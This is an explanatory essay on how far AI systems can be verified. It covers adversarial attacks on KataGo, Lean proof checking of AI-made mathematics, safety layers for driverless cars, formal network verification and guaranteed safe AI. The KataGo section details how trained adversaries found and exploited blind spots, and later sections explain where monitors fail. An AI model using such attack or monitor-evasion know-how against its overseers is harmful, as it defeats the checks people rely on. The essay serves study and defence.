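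A forced checkmate is another exception, because anyone can confirm it by checking each defence. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a puzzle in which Black can force mate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela still gave Black less than a 6 percent chance of winning. 92.5 percent of its search had gone to a tempting capture, and the point of the right line becomes clear only at the end. A person with the solution could show in a few minutes that Leela was wrong. But most positions have no forced mate within reach, so people can't check Leela's evaluation of them this way.

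Game-playing engines have an excellent record against people and each other. A win shows that one player did better than the other, but both may have missed the best move many times. The record also covers only the positions that came up. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, people can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the usual requirement for safety-critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. Even then, the figure holds only if future cases resemble the trials, and an opponent can look for cases that don't.

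### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as Leela does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called *adversaries*, purely to beat KataGo. An adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network for the moves it would play in reply, but had no access to the network's parameters.

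The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then added a handwritten rule that KataGo could pass only when passing couldn't change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. So they trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

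| KataGo's search per move (visits) | Games won by the second adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the next.

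People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

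KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang's team knew, no one had exploited these weaknesses. Once the researchers knew about the rings, they could find a few units in layer 26 of the network that react to them. The attack required no understanding of the network, and people learned from it where to look inside.

### How the defences fared

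In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08 percent of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was a longer run of the developers' own training. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case convolution had caused the problem. They then trained new adversaries against each.

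| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last of the nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
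| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The new adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Attackers also needed more computation than before, though still much less than the defenders. The adversary in the first row used about 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. Yet each defended program still lost to some version of a trick that people can explain to a novice. The rings differ in ways that look minor to a human player, but what the networks learned about one ring didn't carry over well to the next.

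A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suggests that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. Haque and colleagues found a similar pattern in one chess ending, where Leela's network made more mistakes at the distances from mate that had the fewest positions. If this is right, making a program stronger on average won't necessarily remove such gaps, because it can improve a lot without encountering these rare positions. KataGo's public training run switched to stronger transformer networks in August 2026, but the project's updates don't mention a test against ring attacks.

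Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, Go should favor the defender, because the rules are exact, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs play far better than people. Training an adversary is also a useful check because it can prove that a weakness exists, though a failed attack doesn't show that a better attacker would fail too.

### How Lean accepts a proof from anyone

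Mathematics, unlike Go, allows a check that covers every case at once. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. A complete proof gives the rule and the earlier results that justify each step, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the steps one by one. For example, if the proof has established A and that A implies B, the kernel accepts B as the next step. It would reject that step if the second result were that A implies C instead.

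The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it and however convincing it sounds, so a proof that passes counts for as much from an unreliable model as from a famous mathematician. People still have to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and the basic assumptions, or axioms, but that is much less to trust than a network with billions of parameters. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so people can see whether a proof relies on an extra assumption or leaves a gap. Prose proofs are harder to check. When OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such arguments needed expert review to establish whether they were correct.

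### Formal engines inside the system and after it

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, searches for proofs with a handwritten formal engine and a language model. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't complete the proof, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC. The engine can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because only the engine draws conclusions. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems.

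AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in Lean from the start. A network proposes steps, Lean accepts or rejects them, and successful proofs become training data. After people translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal.

OpenAI's recent general models formalize their arguments last. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes how an internal model found ten new results using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote each argument in Lean.

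The local smoothing proof of October 2026 followed the same order. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. OpenAI's models proved his conjecture in every dimension. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that they produced the proof on October 18 and the Lean version the next day.

| System | When the formal engine is used | What it does |
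|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Throughout the search | Draws every conclusion |
| AlphaProof | Throughout training and search | Tests each step and supplies the reward |
| OpenAI's general models | After the argument exists | Tests the finished proof |

An engine inside the system catches false steps early and gives the network something exact to learn from, but it restricts the work to ideas that someone has formalized. A general model can explore in ordinary language and borrow from any field. The difference hardly matters for verification, because a proof that passes the kernel is equally sound however the system found it. The general models' success suggests that, at least in mathematics, people can keep the readable, handwritten part very small and put it at the end.

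### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. Whether that statement means what people intended is a separate question. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. A correct formal version is

for every n, there is a prime p > n such that p + 2 is prime

If the author leaves out "p > n", the pair 3 and 5 proves the statement for every n. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture. This mistake is easy to spot, but research statements can depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the meaning. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture on how hard some computing problems are.

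People also have to notice how much of a result the check covers. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which required only one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one, while the six accompanying papers say there are infinitely many. After OpenAI's models showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published version was narrower than the announcement. Even when a theorem has been formally proved, the paper describing it can contain a faulty argument.

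A verified proof may explain very little at first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a problem he had partly solved in 2016 and always meant to return to. He presumed that OpenAI's proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it, and he called the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. The check is enough for people who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want ideas they can use elsewhere, and for that they have to understand the proof.

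### Safety layers around a learned planner

A handwritten program can check each planned path before a driverless car follows it, although there isn't time to prove every steering command correct. Ullrich and colleagues argue that the car's learned components must either never fail or have a monitor that catches their errors in time. Engineers need the monitor because nobody can show that a learned component will never fail.

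Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead shows what such a layer can guarantee. In 2017 Mobileye's researchers proposed a set of driving rules that includes this minimum distance:

d = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The formula covers the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car behind accelerates at a for its whole response time r and only then brakes, at b. With both cars at 20 meters per second, r = 0.5, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 meters. If the planner's path would bring the car closer than that, the safety layer brakes instead, and this check doesn't require anyone to understand how the planner works.

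The guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. On ice, the car may not be able to brake at 5 meters per second squared, which would make b wrong. More often, the error would come from perception. If a learned network reports a gap of 32 meters when the real one is 25, the safety layer approves a dangerous path. If the network misses the other car altogether, the layer can't check the path against it. Waymo's safety layer, for example, relies on a learned part of the system to report objects.

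Bloomfield and Rushby prefer putting simple guards around learned parts to trusting the parts themselves, but they accept that guards in physical systems usually depend on learned perception. Among other measures, they suggest using several independent ways of perceiving the same scene. If two detectors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both miss her once in a million cases. But if fog blinds both detectors once in 10,000 cases, the combined system fails at least that often, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

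A checking layer also needs a safe alternative when it rejects a plan. A train can halt, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. Modules also become harder to check separately as they influence each other. If a system predicts that a pedestrian will wait and therefore monitors her less closely, it may fail to detect her stepping into the road and so not correct the prediction. Ullrich and colleagues warn that such circular reasoning can cause bad behavior even when every value the modules exchange is permissible.

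### Proofs about the network itself

Instead of guarding a network, researchers can try to prove something about it. A test runs one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover a whole range. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 3), h₂ = max(0, 5 − x), output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output stays below 3.5 whenever x is between 4 and 6. Over that range h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 4. This limit is too high to prove the claim, because it adds the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 6, to the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 4. If the engineers split the range at 5, the limits become 2 + 1 = 3 for the lower half and 3 + 0 = 3 for the upper. This proves that the output never exceeds 3 for any of the infinitely many values of x in the range.

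The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Each hidden unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Good methods rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017 a program called Reluplex proved properties of networks of that size that advise drones on avoiding collisions. For example, it proved that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, a network won't output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later methods have handled much larger image networks, but they typically show only that tiny changes to one particular picture won't change its label. Language models have billions of parameters, and their inputs are far more varied.

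Faster methods would solve only part of the problem, because engineers also have to state precisely what they want to prove. The drone property is easy to state because distance and speed are inputs to the network. To prove that a vision network never misses a pedestrian, engineers would have to define, in terms of pixels, every image that contains one. If they could do that, they wouldn't need the network. KataGo's developers would likewise need a usable definition of every position in which a ring of stones is in danger.

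### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with its world model, safety specification and verifier, combines these ideas in a general proposal. For a plan, the verifier might show that

probability of breaking the specification ≤ ε

in every situation the world model allows. If ε is one in a million per day, 1,000 robots would break the rule less than once in two years on average. The system could also supply the proof with its plan, as a model does with a theorem, so that nobody would have to prove anything about its network.

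Several of the checks described above already have these three parts.

| Task | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | None needed | The formal statement | Lean's kernel |
| Playing a seven-piece ending | The rules of chess | Don't throw away a win or draw | Tablebase |
| Following another car | Limits on braking and response time | Don't hit the car ahead | Distance rule |
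| Handling a company's correspondence | How readers think and react | Don't deceive or manipulate them | None known |

The parts get harder to write further down the table. In the last row, the world model would have to predict what a reader will believe after reading an email, and the specification would have to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which people can't do with a formula. This difficulty is the main objection to guaranteed safe AI as a plan for general systems. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

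A wrong world model also undermines the number that the proof supplies. The real risk is limited only by

ε + probability that the world does something the model excludes

A proven limit of one in a million gives little assurance if the model leaves out an event that happens once in 1,000 days. The proposal recommends making the model more cautious, but that can rule out useful plans. If a hospital robot's model assumes any patient could fall into the robot's path at any moment, the only plan that passes may be to stand still.

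AI systems could help write the models and specifications, and they are already good at putting mathematics into formal language. People would then have to judge whether the result matches what they meant, as they do with the formal statement of a theorem. That is feasible for a one-line statement about primes, but a world model for a hospital might run to millions of lines.

The proposal looks more realistic for limited parts of a broad task, such as enforcing an office assistant's spending limit, because engineers can define a payment exactly and route every payment through one checked program. They would still have no proof about what the assistant writes to the person who approves its purchases.
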